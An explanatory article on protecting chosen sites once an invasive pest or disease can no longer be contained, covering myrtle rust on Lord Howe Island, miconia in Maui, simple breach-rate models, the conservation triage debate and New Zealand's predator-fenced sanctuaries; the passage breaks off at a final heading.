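# Asset protection and shielding after containment of a spreading threat has failed

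## What is asset protection, and when does it replace containment?

Asset protection is a way of managing a pest, disease or other spreading threat that has become too widespread to remove or to hold inside a boundary. Managers stop trying to control the threat everywhere and defend chosen sites, populations or systems while it persists around them. The term comes from biosecurity, the work of keeping harmful organisms out of a country or region and limiting the damage from those that get in. Health authorities face the same choice in an epidemic. Once an infection circulates too widely for tracing and quarantine to stop it, they have to decide how much effort to put into lowering transmission across the whole population and how much into keeping the infection away from the people it is most likely to kill. Organisations also face this choice with malicious software that copies itself from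 machine to machine. They cannot clean every computer they connect to, but they can choose which of their own systems to isolate and watch most closely.

Myrtle rust, a fungal disease of the plant family that includes eucalypts, paperbarks and tea-trees, is a threat of this kind. According to the Invasive Species Council's *Meet the Invaders*, it was first officially detected in Australia on 23 April 2010 at a nursery in New South Wales, when it affected only two private properties. Within nine months it was in bushland, and by 2011 it had reached Queensland and Victoria. Leonard (2025), in *Australasian Myrtle Rust Conference 2025*, counts more than 350 susceptible Australian species, four of which New South Wales has listed as critically endangered because of the rust. Its spores travel on the wind, and clearing them from the forests of eastern Australia is not realistic.

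Lord Howe Island, about 600 kilometres off that coast, is still worth defending. Summerell, in *Five days and five discoveries on Lord Howe Island*, counts more than 100 plant species and subspecies that grow nowhere else, on an island of roughly 16 square kilometres, and five native species in the myrtle family. Detector dogs meet arriving visitors, who disinfect their shoes at the airport and again at the start of each walking trail. The rust still reached the island in 2016, when crews eradicated it, and again in 2023. That March the Lord Howe Island Board, which governs the island, closed the main park preserve after new infections were found near its boundary; tracks began to reopen within weeks, as the Lord Howe Island Museum's *Myrtle Rust update 25th March* (2023) records. Closing tracks does not stop the wind from carrying spores, and the board's chair, Atticus Fleming, wrote in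 its *Myrtle Rust Response* (2023) that the only answer to windborne spread was to find and treat every infection as fast and as thoroughly as possible. The islanders cannot influence how many spores leave the mainland, and Summerell expects the rust to come back.

### The invasion curve

Managers often place a pest on an invasion curve, which plots the area the pest occupies against time. The curve is flat while the species is absent or rare, rises steeply as it spreads, and levels off once it fills its suitable habitat. Egawa, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *The IPBES invasion-management framework supports informed decision-making for managing biological invasions*, trace the diagram to a 1995 paper on plant invasions by Hobbs and Humphries, who plotted abundance instead of area. The version most managers would recognise is in the *Invasive Plants and Animals Policy Framework* (2010),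 published by the government of the Australian state of Victoria. It divides the curve into prevention, eradication, containment and asset protection.

Prevention covers the period before a species can reproduce and spread unaided. Officials work out which species would do serious harm, watch the routes they might arrive by, and remove any they find.

Eradication means removing every individual from a defined area, and it quickly becomes less likely to succeed as the area grows. Suppose a weed expands by a fraction *r* of its area each year, and crews can find and clear *c* hectares a year. The infestation shrinks only while its area is below *c*/*r*. If the weed grows by half each year and crews clear 200 hectares a year, they can eradicate it only if they start when it covers less than 400 hectares. If they start at 500 hectares, the weed adds 250 hectares in the first year, more than they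 can clear, and the infestation keeps growing. Real weeds are harder to eradicate than this because the last plants take the longest to find and seeds can survive in the soil for decades.

The Victorian Government, drawing on an analysis of weed programmes, concluded that eradication almost never succeeds above about 1,000 hectares and often fails on much smaller infestations. This limit does not apply to other kinds of pest. Hester and Bland (2024), in *Prepare, Respond, and Recover*, report that 85% of about 1,200 attempts to eradicate mammals from islands succeeded, regardless of island size. People have to walk to each weed to remove it, but they can use baits and lures to draw animals to traps.

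Containment leaves the core of an infestation in place and tries to stop it spreading. Crews destroy outlying patches and hold a line around the main one. This work has no natural end date, so the costs can continue indefinitely. Containment can still be worthwhile even if the line eventually breaks, because delay postpones the damage and gives researchers time to find better tools. The Victorian Government reserved the term for an intensive and costly effort that only a small number of high-risk species would justify, but managers have not always been so strict. *A review and refinement of the concept of containment* (2020) found vague and inconsistent use of the term and a common assumption that containment is the valid fall-back whenever eradication fails. Some pests, however, spread in ways that no affordable containment line will stop, and for those a manager may do better to go straight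 from failed eradication to protecting particular places.

Under the Victorian definition, asset protection begins when a species is so widespread that controlling it everywhere would be inefficient and containing it would bring a low return. Managers first rank the assets worth protecting, such as a rare plant community, a water supply or an Aboriginal heritage site. For each one, they assess every serious threat, including salinity and fire as well as pests, and then ask whether a workable technique exists, what it would cost at that site, and whether the benefit exceeds the cost. Sometimes they leave the pest alone because another threat that nobody can manage will ruin the site anyway. A short eradication campaign on a small area can justify techniques that temporarily damage the site, but a treatment that managers must repeat for decades can degrade the asset they are protecting.

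### What the return figures rest on

The Victorian diagram lists an economic return for each stage, about 1:100 for prevention, 1:25 for eradication, 1:5–10 for containment and 1:1–5 for asset protection. Taken literally, these ratios mean that a dollar spent on prevention avoids about $100 of harm, while a dollar spent on asset protection avoids about $1 to $5.

These numbers deserve very little weight. The Victorian Government cited "analyses of biosecurity programs" for the general ordering, and an economic model of weeds in the grains industry, but it cited no study next to the diagram to support the four ratios. Egawa and colleagues state that the ratios were based on supposition, in line with the principle that prevention is better than cure, rather than robust economic evidence. A later Victorian document, the *Eastern Region Pest Animal Strategy 2020–2030*, reprints them labelled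 "indicative only".

The stages are also hard to compare. Prevention has to cover many species, most of which are not yet present, while control covers only those that spread. Eradicating a small population may be cheap, but proving afterwards that none survive can be expensive. Egawa and colleagues left the ratios out of their framework for reasons like these, though they still expect cost-effectiveness to fall as an invasion advances.

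That ordering is plausible, with one large exception. Biological control, the release of a natural enemy that spreads by itself, usually targets pests that are already widespread, yet the Victorian Government cites an estimate that Australia has gained about $23 for every dollar spent on it against weeds since 1903. Even correct averages would mainly help a government dividing its budget before the next pest arrives. Once a pest is everywhere, the hundredfold return is no longer available, and an average return of between one and five is little help in judging whether a particular island or forest is worth the cost of defending.

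### Asset protection and its neighbours

Asset protection draws a boundary around the thing under threat, whereas containment draws it around the threat. A failed containment line exposes all the clean territory beyond it, but if the defence of one asset fails, the others may still hold.

Suppression means keeping the threat at a low level across the whole territory. Hester and Bland call this impact reduction, and their example is the emerald ash borer, a beetle that attacks ash trees in North America. Managers there tried eradication, moved to containment, then attacked outlying populations beyond the containment zone, and finally turned to biological control. Suppression gives some relief to every ash tree within its reach, including trees that managers would not have ranked as assets. Asset protection concentrates the relief on chosen assets and leaves the rest of the territory to the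 pest. The two can work together, since fewer pests outside a defended site should mean fewer arriving at its boundary.

Adaptation changes the asset so it can live with the threat. The response to myrtle rust includes both asset protection and adaptation. Leonard describes community groups around Auckland who spray fungicide on young swamp maire, a critically threatened New Zealand tree, and on the flowers and fruit of mature trees so they can collect healthy seed. This is asset protection because the trees remain as susceptible as before, and the spraying has to continue for as long as the rust is present. Researchers are also looking at selecting and breeding from wild plants that resist the disease, which would be adaptation.

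Definitions of "asset protection" vary. Hester and Bland treat it as another name for mitigation, in which managers look after the affected species or ecosystem without acting directly on the pest, and they note that people in agriculture often call this adaptation. The Victorian definition includes killing the pest at the site. The term is used here in a narrower sense, closer to the Victorian one, in which the aim is to keep the threat off the asset, or at least to keep its numbers there low.

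### Judging that a pest has got away

The decision to give up on an earlier stage depends mainly on how large the infestation is, whether crews can find it before it breeds, whether they can remove it faster than it spreads, and whether it will return from somewhere else. Hester and Bland's definition of eradication applies only where recolonisation is unlikely. For a programme at the containment stage, the Victorian Government asks whether the boundary has held, whether the core has shrunk and whether crews are eliminating the outlying patches.

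Perth, in Western Australia, recently faced such a judgement over the polyphagous shot-hole borer, a tiny beetle that farms a fungus inside living trees. Infested trees can die within two years. The National Management Group, which decides Australia's national response on the advice of an expert committee on plant pests, endorsed a three-year eradication plan in October 2022 (Department of Agriculture, *National Management Group Communiqué*, 2022). In June 2025 it concluded that eradication was no longer technically feasible. The Department of Agriculture's *National Management Group Communiqué* (2025) cites the nature of the pest, the lack of effective chemical treatments and the difficulty of finding infestations. Western Australia's Department of Primary Industries and Regional Development also told residents that carrying on would have meant felling a very large number of the trees that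 eradication was meant to save, with little prospect of success (*Polyphagous shot-hole borer*).

WALGA (2025), the association of the state's local councils, was "deeply disappointed" by the decision. By then, crews had removed 4,734 infested mature trees. The technical tests narrow the decision but do not settle how many trees, or how much money, a small chance of success is worth. Perth at least got an explicit decision, whereas Hester and Bland observe that many programmes start as eradication and become something else by default when the pest proves too hard to control.

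### Where the curve misleads

The group's decision ended the attempt at eradication, but containment continued. The Town of Bassendean's *Polyphagous Shot-Hole Borer* explains that by November 2025 the quarantine covered the whole metropolitan area and was divided into a containment zone and an inner management zone, where the programme of tree removal and pruning has stopped. The City of Vincent's *Polyphagous shot-hole borer* describes trial treatments for high-value heritage trees inside the management zone, and new planting there of species that the beetle does not infest. Containment, asset protection and adaptation are therefore all being applied to the same pest in the same city.

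The stage also depends on the scale being considered. For Australia as a whole, defending Lord Howe is asset protection against an established disease, while for the island's board it is prevention, with eradication whenever the rust gets in. The Victorian Government's framework allows for this because it can apply at any scale from the nation to a single property, and defending an asset may involve local prevention, eradication or containment.

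A pest can also move back along the curve. Rats reached Lord Howe from a shipwreck in 1918 and stayed for a century, long past the point at which someone following the curve would give up on removal. A baiting campaign in 2019, of a kind New Zealand had used on many of its islands, appears to have removed them. *Lord Howe Island Group* (2025), an assessment by the International Union for Conservation of Nature, reports one live rodent in April 2021 and none detected since that year. It also reports that the island declared African big-headed ants eradicated in April 2018 but found another infestation that October and more in 2019 and 2023.

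A more basic limit is that the curve came from experience with plants on land, where people can map the edges of an infestation. In 2023, IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses evidence on biodiversity, published a revised framework with separate diagrams for two kinds of environment, which Egawa and colleagues explain. On land and in closed waters such as isolated lakes, managers can act usefully at every stage, shifting their focus from routes of entry and particular species towards sites and ecosystems as the invasion matures. For a widespread species on land, biological control is the only generally viable way to act on the species as a whole, and the remaining effort goes into restoring chosen places.

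In the sea, and in rivers and lakes that connect to other waters, most of those options disappear. Larvae and spores drift unseen, and people often discover a new species only after it has spread. Early eradication has worked in a few enclosed places, such as Darwin in northern Australia, where an invasive mussel was removed. Efforts against crayfish in Malta and mussels in North American lakes failed, probably because crews could not treat all the connected water and the animals returned from the untreated parts. Egawa and colleagues conclude that only prevention has consistent evidence behind it in such waters, and that invaded marine sites cannot currently be restored, although better detection and restoration techniques may change this. Once an invader enters an open bay, managers may have no later stage to fall back on.

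## What decides whether a defended refuge holds?

Asset protection works by creating refuges, places or groups that stay free of a threat established outside them. Hardly any boundary is perfect. Myrtle rust, for example, has reached Lord Howe Island twice. How well a refuge does therefore depends on how often the threat gets in and how quickly people find and remove it. The same simple calculation combines these two factors for an island, a captive colony or a building full of frail people.

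### How often the threat gets in

For a breach to happen, something must cross the boundary, it must be carrying the threat, and the threat must get past whatever checks it meets and establish itself inside. The breach rate, *L*, is the product of three numbers:

*L* = (contacts across the boundary per day) × (share of contacts carrying the threat) × (chance that a carrying contact gets through)

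The outside pressure on the refuge depends on the number of contacts and the share of them that carry the threat. Its managers can often reduce the number of contacts and can make each one safer, but they usually have little control over how common the threat is outside.

If breaches arrive independently at a steady rate of *L* per day, the chance of no breach in *T* days is exp(−*LT*). The chance of no breach in one day is roughly 1 − *L*, the chance of none in two days is that number squared, and multiplying over many days gives the exponential.

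In an illustrative case with invented numbers, 50 staff enter a closed site every day, 1% of them are infectious, and each day that an infectious person works there carries a 5% chance of starting an outbreak. *L* is then 50 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.025 a day, which is one outbreak every 40 days on average. The chance of 60 days without an outbreak is exp(−1.5), about 22%. If only 0.1% of staff are infectious and the site's own practices stay the same, *L* falls to 0.0025 and the chance rises to about 86%.

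Better precautions at the door could improve the odds just as much. The table gives the chance of 60 clean days for the same 50 staff, with the original precautions and with precautions ten times as good.

| Share of staff infectious | 5% chance of an outbreak per infectious staff-day | 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | practically zero | 22% |
| 1% | 22% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 98.5% |

Suppression outside and protection inside therefore complement each other, especially when infection outside is high. With 10% of staff infectious, the site would expect 15 outbreaks in 60 days, and even a tenfold improvement at the door would give it only a 22% chance of avoiding any outbreak. Lower infection outside then adds 64 percentage points. Managers can also make moderate improvements to both. Cutting both the infectious share and the risk per infectious staff-day to about a third of their original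 values does as much as cutting either one to a tenth, and two moderate improvements are often easier to find than one extreme one.

### How long a breach lasts

Many refuges survive a breach if someone notices it. Suppose each breach takes a time *C* to find and clear. The refuge then alternates between clean spells, which last 1/*L* on average, and occupied spells, which last *C*, so it is occupied for a fraction *LC*/(1 + *LC*) of the time. In the example, with *L* at 0.025 a day and 20 days to clear each outbreak, the site is occupied a third of the time. Clearing outbreaks in 10 days reduces that to a fifth. If clearing still takes 20 days but *L* falls to 0.0025 a day, the site is occupied just under 5% of the time.

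Whether managers should work harder on *L* or on *C* depends on how fast the threat does its damage. If a predator can kill the last breeding birds in a few nights, even quick detection may come too late, so protecting them depends almost entirely on keeping the predator out. Crews have much longer to find a weed that takes four years to set seed.

These formulas are a starting point, but real refuges differ from them in important ways. The outside share changes over time, and in an epidemic such as COVID-19 it depends on how everyone else behaves. Breaches can cluster, for instance when infected staff travel to work together. An average chance of getting through is misleading when an opponent studies the boundary and targets its weakest point. If nobody is looking for breaches, *C* has no upper limit.

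### Several refuges, one cause of failure

One response to an unreliable refuge is to set up more refuges. Suppose a species lives in five refuges, each with a 20% chance of being lost over a given period. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

If there is also a 5% chance of an event that would destroy all five refuges together, the chance of total loss rises to about 5%, more than 150 times higher than without it. Adding five more refuges of the same kind would barely change this, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared event. Even the third refuge helps only modestly, since the chance of total loss is about 9% with two refuges, 6% with three and 5% with five.

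Refuges can share a cause of failure even without a single catastrophe. Suppose that each refuge has a 5% chance of failing in four years out of five, and an 80% chance in the fifth, bad year. The average for any one refuge is still 20% a year, so its manager would see nothing unusual in the long-run figures. But the chance of losing all five in the same year is now about 6.6%, roughly 200 times the figure for independent refuges. The same risk applies to five gardens of rare plants exposed to the same windborne spores, five colonies that share a feed supplier, or five sanctuaries that depend on one annual budget.

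Dividing a refuge into separate sites reduces the risk that one breach will spread through all of it. However, five equal sites have about 2.2 times the total boundary of a single site of the same shape and combined area, which may give the threat more places to cross. Each site also needs its own staff and supplies to be independent of the others. Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on whether a breach that spreads through one large refuge is a greater danger than a series of local breaches at several small ones.

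### Choosing what to defend

Value is the natural starting point for ranking assets, but irreplaceability, defensibility and cost also matter. Irreplaceability is separate from value. If a ridge is lost, a plant that grows only there is gone for good, but one that grows on twenty ridges is not. Defensibility depends largely on *L* and *C*, because a site is easier to hold if little crosses its boundary and crews can search it quickly.

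Vucetich, Nelson and Bruskotter (2017), in *Conservation Triage Falls Short Because Conservation Is Not Like Emergency Medicine*, set out a formula that advocates of ranking use to combine such considerations, before going on to criticise it:

efficiency = (value × benefit × chance of success) ÷ cost

The benefit here is the difference that defence makes, so a less valuable site can rank above a more valuable one, even if it was safer to begin with. Suppose a famous forest is worth 100 units, and spending $1 million would raise its chance of survival from 10% to 40%. A lesser forest is worth 40 units, and spending $200,000 would raise its chance from 50% to 90%. The famous forest gains 30 expected units for $1 million. The lesser one gains 16 for $200,000, or 80 per million, so it ranks first.

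Managers need to choose refuges as a set, because a single event can destroy more than one, and scoring each site alone misses that risk. A second refuge for the same species is worth much more if it would survive the event that destroys the first.

### Miconia in the East Maui Watershed

*Miconia calvescens*, a tree from Central and South America, illustrates these choices. Someone planted it as an ornamental at Hāna, on the Hawaiian island of Maui, in the early 1970s, but people didn't recognise it as a major invader until two decades later. It forms dense stands that crowd out native plants and leave the soil exposed to erosion. The East Maui Watershed, about 50,000 hectares of forest on the slope of the Haleakalā volcano, supports more than 100 threatened and endangered species and recharges over a trillion litres of groundwater a year.

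Crews tried to eradicate the tree and removed more than a million plants by 2012. As support fell, they switched to containment and began firing herbicide capsules from helicopters at outlying plants. That left a core of about 2,000 hectares to fill with fruiting trees.

Leary, Mahnken and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Life-History Traits of Miconia (Miconia calvescens) through Management*, asked what the helicopter work had done for the most important part of the watershed. They first estimated how far the tree spreads. They matched almost 115,000 location records, covering about 1.5 million plants, to the nearest mature tree recorded at least a year earlier, which they treated as the parent. Half of the young plants were within about 37 metres of that tree, 99% were within 549 metres, and the rest were up to 1,636 metres away. The same matching suggested that it takes about 17 years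 for 99% of the seeds in the soil to be exhausted.

They then simulated a single tree that matures in a new place. Such a tree can produce more than 80,000 seeds in its first fruiting year. They assumed that 320 of these would yield plants able to mature, scattered evenly in every direction across a circle of 841 hectares. If crews remove about 72% of the young plants each year, none matures and the seed bank runs out in the 24th year. This takes about 30 hours of helicopter searching and costs just under US$42,000. About 88% of the search effort goes to the most distant 1% of the offspring.

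A small shortfall in the removal rate can turn success into failure. When crews remove 69.5% of the population a year, it grows faster than they can remove it. At 69.7% they eventually succeed, but it takes 80 years and about 255 hours of searching. Removing 99.9% a year takes only 161 hours. A manager who is unsure of the threshold should therefore aim well above it.

To value the past work, Leary and colleagues marked out a priority area of 20,863 hectares between 400 and 1,220 metres above sea level. An irrigation system draws its water from the lower edge of this area, and native plants grow more densely there. They drew two buffers below the area, reaching 549 and 1,636 metres from its edge, from which seeds could still arrive. They counted the benefit of killing each young plant that crews removed between 2012 and 2016 as the future cost of removing the offspring it would otherwise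 have left in the priority area.

Crews did 27% of their work inside the priority area, and by this measure that work produced 87% of the area's protection. Each dollar spent there avoided about US$184 in future costs, compared with US$27 in the nearer buffer and US$3 in the farther one.

The 87% is a share of avoided cost, and the difference between zones is smaller when measured by area. Work inside the priority area gave some protection to 42% of it, compared with 22% and 6% for work in the two buffers. The calculation assumes that each plant would have matured if crews had left it alone, and that managers would later have paid to remove all of its offspring. It excludes the value of the water and the native species. The ranking of the zones follows largely from the dispersal distances, since a tree a kilometre below the boundary sends very few seeds across it.

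In an earlier version of the analysis, *Advancing the Science of Miconia Management and Development of HBT capabilities*, Leary, Burnett and colleagues (2018) found almost the same split, with 27% of the investment giving 86% of the protection. But they put the return at only about US$5 for each dollar spent, and work in both buffers cost more than it saved. They used much the same flight records, but a smaller priority area and somewhat different assumptions. It seems safe to conclude that work close to the asset protects it best. The US$184 figure is not a sound basis for a budget, because it is some 37 times the earlier estimate.

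These figures are hard to use to justify a retreat, because crews achieved the 2012–2016 results while also spending nearly three-quarters of their effort outside the priority area. If they stop working outside that area, more trees will mature near its edge and increase the pressure on it. Leary and colleagues accept in the later study that unchecked populations will eventually breach the defended zone. *Where To Aim*, a University of Hawaiʻi thesis that modelled the same choice over decades, found that containment close to the parent tree was the better option when the assets were far away, and that aggressive control was more cost-effective than permissive control in every scenario.

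People can also carry seeds much farther than birds do. The researchers found 81 plants more than 2 kilometres from any known parent, one of them almost 8 kilometres away, and traced many of them to human activity. A buffer based on ordinary seed dispersal will not stop seeds carried this way. In 2022 crews were clearing mature trees near the Hāna Highway to keep seeds from spreading along it, according to the Maui Invasive Species Committee's *Detection & Control of Invasive Species in Maui County* (2024).

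That committee, which coordinates the work on the island, has not switched to asset protection. *HBT Intervention Strategies Protecting Critical Habitat Assets* (2025) cites an estimate from the 2016 fiscal year that Hawaiʻi was investing only 40% of what successful containment would require, a shortfall that should trigger a retreat to priority assets. In 2022 the committee's strategy was still containment, although mature and near-mature plants kept establishing in outlying areas, including parts of Haleakalā National Park. The Maui Invasive Species Committee's *Invasive Plant Detection and Control* gives the aim as holding miconia in East Maui until a long-term solution such as biological control is ready. This is reasonable if an effective natural enemy arrives soon. If not, the committee will have spent money on containment it could not sustain while the tree moved closer to the upper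 forest.

### The argument over triage

Defending the upper watershed first means leaving much of the lower forest to miconia. Conservationists call this kind of choice triage, after the sorting of casualties in emergency medicine, and have argued about it for more than twenty years.

Bottrill, Joseph and colleagues (2008) defended conservation triage in *Is conservation triage just smart decision making?*, arguing that conservation, like emergency medicine, has to use scarce resources wisely. According to Discover's *Should Conservationists Allow Some Species to Die Out*, their co-author Hugh Possingham calculated that the money needed to save the North Island brown kiwi could protect six other threatened species in New Zealand. Refusing to rank species does not remove this trade-off. Pannell Discussions' *Environmental triage* describes the choice as between systematic triage and the ad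 hoc triage that already happens. ASU News' *On the topic of strategic prioritization, or 'species triage'* (2017) adds that spending money on a popular animal already pushes others towards extinction, and that ranking forces people to admit it.

Hawaiʻi's budget shows what can happen when projects are not sharply ranked. For the 2025 fiscal year, agencies asked the state's invasive species council for about US$8.1 million across 19 projects, but it had only about US$4.1 million to give. The Hawaiʻi Department of Land and Natural Resources' *Budgetary and Other Issues Regarding Invasive Species* (2025) records that the council found merit in all 19 and partially funded 16, leaving most applicants to seek the rest elsewhere. This is risky where control has a threshold, as in the miconia simulation. If a programme needs to remove 72% of young plants but can afford to remove only half, the infestation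 keeps growing, so the programme does not get a proportionate share of the protection. If applicants cannot make up the shortfall, spreading the cuts evenly could leave several programmes below their thresholds, when the same money would have brought a few of them up to theirs.

The main objection is that ranking makes abandonment seem acceptable. Vucetich and colleagues point out that paramedics at an accident have fixed supplies and a few critical minutes, whereas most conservation crises last for years and a nation can decide to spend more. They worry that an agency that talks constantly about scarcity will undermine its own case for a larger budget. *Triage Approaches Send Adverse Political Signals for Conservation* goes further, arguing that advocating triage loses more in future funding than efficient allocation gains. If so, triage fails by its own standard, but the size of the funding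 loss is an empirical question and probably varies from one government to another.

Vucetich and colleagues also describe cases in which they think officials used efficiency to disguise a political choice. In 2016 the US Fish and Wildlife Service shifted effort away from wild red wolves, citing efficient use of its resources. It published no comparison of the alternatives, and local landowners and state governments strongly opposed the wolves. In Alberta, Canada, researchers estimated that protecting caribou habitat from the oil and forestry industries would mean forgoing more than $100 billion, while controlling wolves would cost tens of millions. The province cited their analysis when it chose wolf control and a fenced caribou population over protecting habitat. Vucetich and colleagues ask whether Alberta was unable to protect the habitat or valued the industries more. The efficiency formula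 cannot answer that question, because people disagree about what value to enter into it.

Other critics doubt that anyone can tell which species are beyond saving. Wiedenfeld, Alberts and colleagues (2021), in *Conservation resource allocation, small population resiliency, and the fallacy of conservation triage*, accept that managers must set priorities but reject writing off any species. The Española giant tortoise recovered from 15 individuals to more than 1,500. The Lord Howe Island stick insect had a known population of 24 after its rediscovery in 2001, and zoo staff have since bred more than 14,500. Talking Plants' *Can we keep all the pieces?* (2009) quotes a reply to Bottrill and colleagues that makes the same point about the whooping crane, which went from 15 birds to more than 500. These recoveries show that a small population is a poor reason to give up, but because they were selected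 as successes, they are little guide to the odds for other species.

Wiedenfeld and colleagues also note that conserving threatened species adequately would cost about US$76 billion a year, a thousandth of the world economy. That is a good argument for a finance minister, but it does not help a field manager whose budget for the year is already set.

Much of the disagreement is about who is choosing. Vucetich and colleagues accept that a person, charity or agency with a set budget has to be selective, but they object to a whole society treating the shortage as unavoidable. Kerrie Wilson, another of Bottrill's co-authors, later moved some way towards the critics. Wilson Conservation Ecology's *Ethics of Conservation Triage* (2016) summarises her argument that decision theory cannot determine what to maximise or for whom, and that triage therefore always involves an ethical choice.

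An agency can rank this year's spending and still hold that the places or species at the bottom matter. Vucetich and colleagues make this distinction, observing that about a third of murders in the United States go unsolved, yet nobody proposes to legalise murder. In practice, the agency would publish a list of what it has left undefended, with the cost of defending it, so that legislators can see what a larger budget would buy.

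The comparison with medicine also fails when the threat spreads, because an abandoned forest full of miconia sends seeds into the defended one, whereas an accident victim whom paramedics leave until last does not injure the people they treat first. The harm from leaving a place undefended therefore includes the extra breaches it causes elsewhere, and a ranking that omits them understates the harm of retreat. Leary and colleagues also warn that a defensive last stand may lead to divestment and the end of the programme, which would leave nobody to defend the upper forest.

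## How well have New Zealand's predator-free islands and fenced sanctuaries held?

New Zealand's birds, reptiles and large insects evolved with almost no land mammals, and many have no defence against animals that hunt by smell or climb to nests. People have since introduced 32 mammal species that still live there. *How pest-fenced ecosanctuaries and Predator Free 2050 can work together better* (Innes, 2024), a review for the country's Department of Conservation, lists 13 that have become widespread, including possums, stoats, ferrets, cats and two kinds of rat. Possums, stoats, cats, ship rats and mice all climb well, so a nest in a tree is little safer than one on the ground.

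Trapping and poisoning in open forest help some native species. But controlling possums often lets ship rats increase, and Predator Free NZ's *Fenced sanctuaries* reports the same effect from removing stoats. New predators also keep arriving. The tīeke (saddleback) and the hihi (stitchbird) need places with almost no predators. Releases of both birds in unfenced sanctuaries failed, at least partly because the birds could not withstand even limited predation (Innes, Lee and colleagues, 2012, *Role of predator-proof fences in restoring New Zealand’s biodiversity*).

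Offshore islands were the first refuges. *Fifty years of rodent eradications in New Zealand* (Russell and Broome, 2016) dates the country's first confirmed rat eradication, on Maria Island, to the same period as a devastating rat invasion of Big South Cape Island. Crews later learned to clear much larger islands by using helicopters with satellite navigation to spread cereal baits containing brodifacoum, a poison that stops blood from clotting. They removed ten mammal species from Rangitoto and Motutapu, two joined islands near Auckland. Innes gives this as the world record for an island.

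Once an island is cleared of predators, staff restock it with animals from surviving populations. Scofield, Cullen and Wang (2011), in *Are predator-proof fences the answer to New Zealand’s terrestrial faunal biodiversity crisis?*, credit this "island ark" approach with saving the black robin and the kākāpō, a flightless parrot. By 2012, however, few suitable islands remained to clear. Islands also lack much of the country's habitat. According to Innes and colleagues, 75 of the 100 types of land environment in one national classification do not occur on any island in areas larger than 100 hectares. People had to build refuges on the mainland to protect wildlife in those environments.

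### Keeping predators out

The surrounding water provides most of an island's protection, but rats and stoats can swim and rodents can stow away. Island managers therefore check boats, food and equipment for stowaways, and keep traps and detection devices in place even when they believe the island is clear.

A mainland fence has to stop animals that jump, climb, dig and squeeze. Zealandia, in a valley close to the centre of Wellington, was the first sanctuary to use the modern design. According to Sanctuaries NZ, it covers 225 hectares inside an 8.6-kilometre fence that cost about NZ$2.2 million. RNZ's *World-renowned Zealandia fence to be replaced 25 years after being built* (2025) describes mouse-proof wire mesh between 2.1 and 2.4 metres high, topped with a rounded metal cap that climbing animals cannot get over. On the outside, a mesh skirt goes about 30 centimetres into the ground and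 then 30 centimetres outwards to stop rabbits digging under the fence. The designers tested a prototype in a warehouse, filming captive animals as they tried to reach food on the other side. Mice wrapped their tails around the bolts under the cap and flicked themselves over, so the designers covered the bolts with a flat metal strip.

Maungatautari, a forested mountain in the Waikato region, is far larger. Its fence runs for 47 kilometres around 3,363 hectares and cost about NZ$14 million. According to Waikato Regional Council's *Sanctuary Mountain Maungatautari*, a wire along the top triggers a text message if anything rests on it for more than three minutes, and the message gives the location to within about a kilometre. Staff then have 90 minutes to get there, a limit based on a study of how long pests typically take to enter. If a tree has gone through the fence, they put up a temporary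 barrier and spend six weeks trapping and monitoring intensively around the spot. Just inside the fence they maintain 406 traps and 776 tracking tunnels, which record animals' footprints. The mountain's 42 streams pass under the fence through culverts or alarmed water gates. The gates are the weakest points because debris can jam them open.

Many of the worst breaches come with bad weather. Ten trees crashed through the Maungatautari fence in one night. The alarm system runs on solar power, and its batteries charge poorly in winter, so storms can cause more breaches just when staff are least able to detect and reach them. At Orokonui, a fenced sanctuary near Dunedin, severe weather in mid-2026 caused $10,000 of damage (Otago Daily Times, *Flood damages ecosanctuary*, 2026). An animal that gets through before staff mend the fence can cost far more than the repair.

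### What gets through

Innes collected breach records from several sanctuaries. The table lists them with the areas, fence lengths and building costs from Scofield and colleagues. It leaves out mice, which many sanctuaries have stopped trying to exclude.

| Sanctuary | Area (ha) | Fence (km) | Building cost (NZ$m) | Recorded entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maungatautari, ring fence | 3,363 | 47 | 14 | 106 animals, 2008–2018 |
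| Orokonui, ring fence | 307 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 13 incursions, 2007–2024 |
| Rotokare, ring fence | 230 | 8.4 | about 2 | 16 ship rats since 2009 |
| Tāwharanui, fenced peninsula | 588 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 83 animals, 2005–2010 |

The ring fences have kept out most animals, but none has kept out all of them. Of the 106 animals trapped inside Maungatautari's fence, 80 were ship rats and 16 were weasels. None of the rats is known to have reached the interior. At roughly ten animals a year, a year without a breach is very unlikely, so the sanctuary's condition depends largely on how quickly staff catch the animals that get in. The rate does not seem to be falling, since staff dealt with 22 incursions in 2022/23.

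Tāwharanui, north of Auckland, needs only a short fence because it is on a peninsula, but animals can walk or swim around the ends. About 14 a year did so, and staff removed them all. Fewer entered Maungatautari through or over a fence nineteen times as long. This comparison is rough because it includes only animals that people found, and better monitoring will find more.

In 2012 Innes and colleagues knew of no possum, hedgehog or rabbit that had got back into a ring-fenced sanctuary, but Innes's later figures include six hedgehogs and a possum at Maungatautari, and a hedgehog and a rabbit at Orokonui. Even so, he judges that staff remove most invaders before they do significant harm. The main exceptions are stoats, which killed saddlebacks at Orokonui and Tāwharanui. Stoats were established at Orokonui for almost a year in 2015 before staff eradicated them.

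Mice have been much harder to keep out. Maungatautari's managers decided in 2011 that they could no longer sustain the constant searching needed to remove every mouse, and mice have been abundant there since. Rotokare, in Taranaki, has cleared each new group with traps or poison, and in 2024 it was mouse-free again. Rotokare is about a fifteenth the size of Maungatautari, so searching all of it is much more practical.

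Zealandia had a serious breach in 2025. A tree fell on the fence during a storm in May, and in June rangers found five dead weasels in their traps within a week. Earlier incursions had involved single weasels. RNZ's *Zealandia celebrates once again being weasel-free* (2025) reports that staff and volunteers spent hundreds of hours on the response, and that managers became confident the valley was clear only after a trained dog searched it for two days. A female weasel can get through a hole the width of a thumb, and traps set for heavier rats and stoats can fail to catch it. The timing was lucky because few birds had eggs or chicks in the nest.

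People can also breach a fence deliberately. On another occasion, somebody cut a hole about 15 by 10 centimetres in Zealandia's fence, just as many birds were starting to breed. Scoop's *Rare And Threatened Species Put At Risk By Vandalism Of Zealandia’s Fence* reports that staff could not tell exactly when the hole was cut, and set traps and cameras in case a predator was already inside.

Fences and water cannot keep out a disease that birds carry. When bird flu reached New Zealand in July 2026, the team that looks after the kākāpō turned to vaccination, starting with 90 birds (Otago Daily Times' *Ninety kākāpō to be vaccinated against bird flu* (2026)).

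### One rat on a rat-free island

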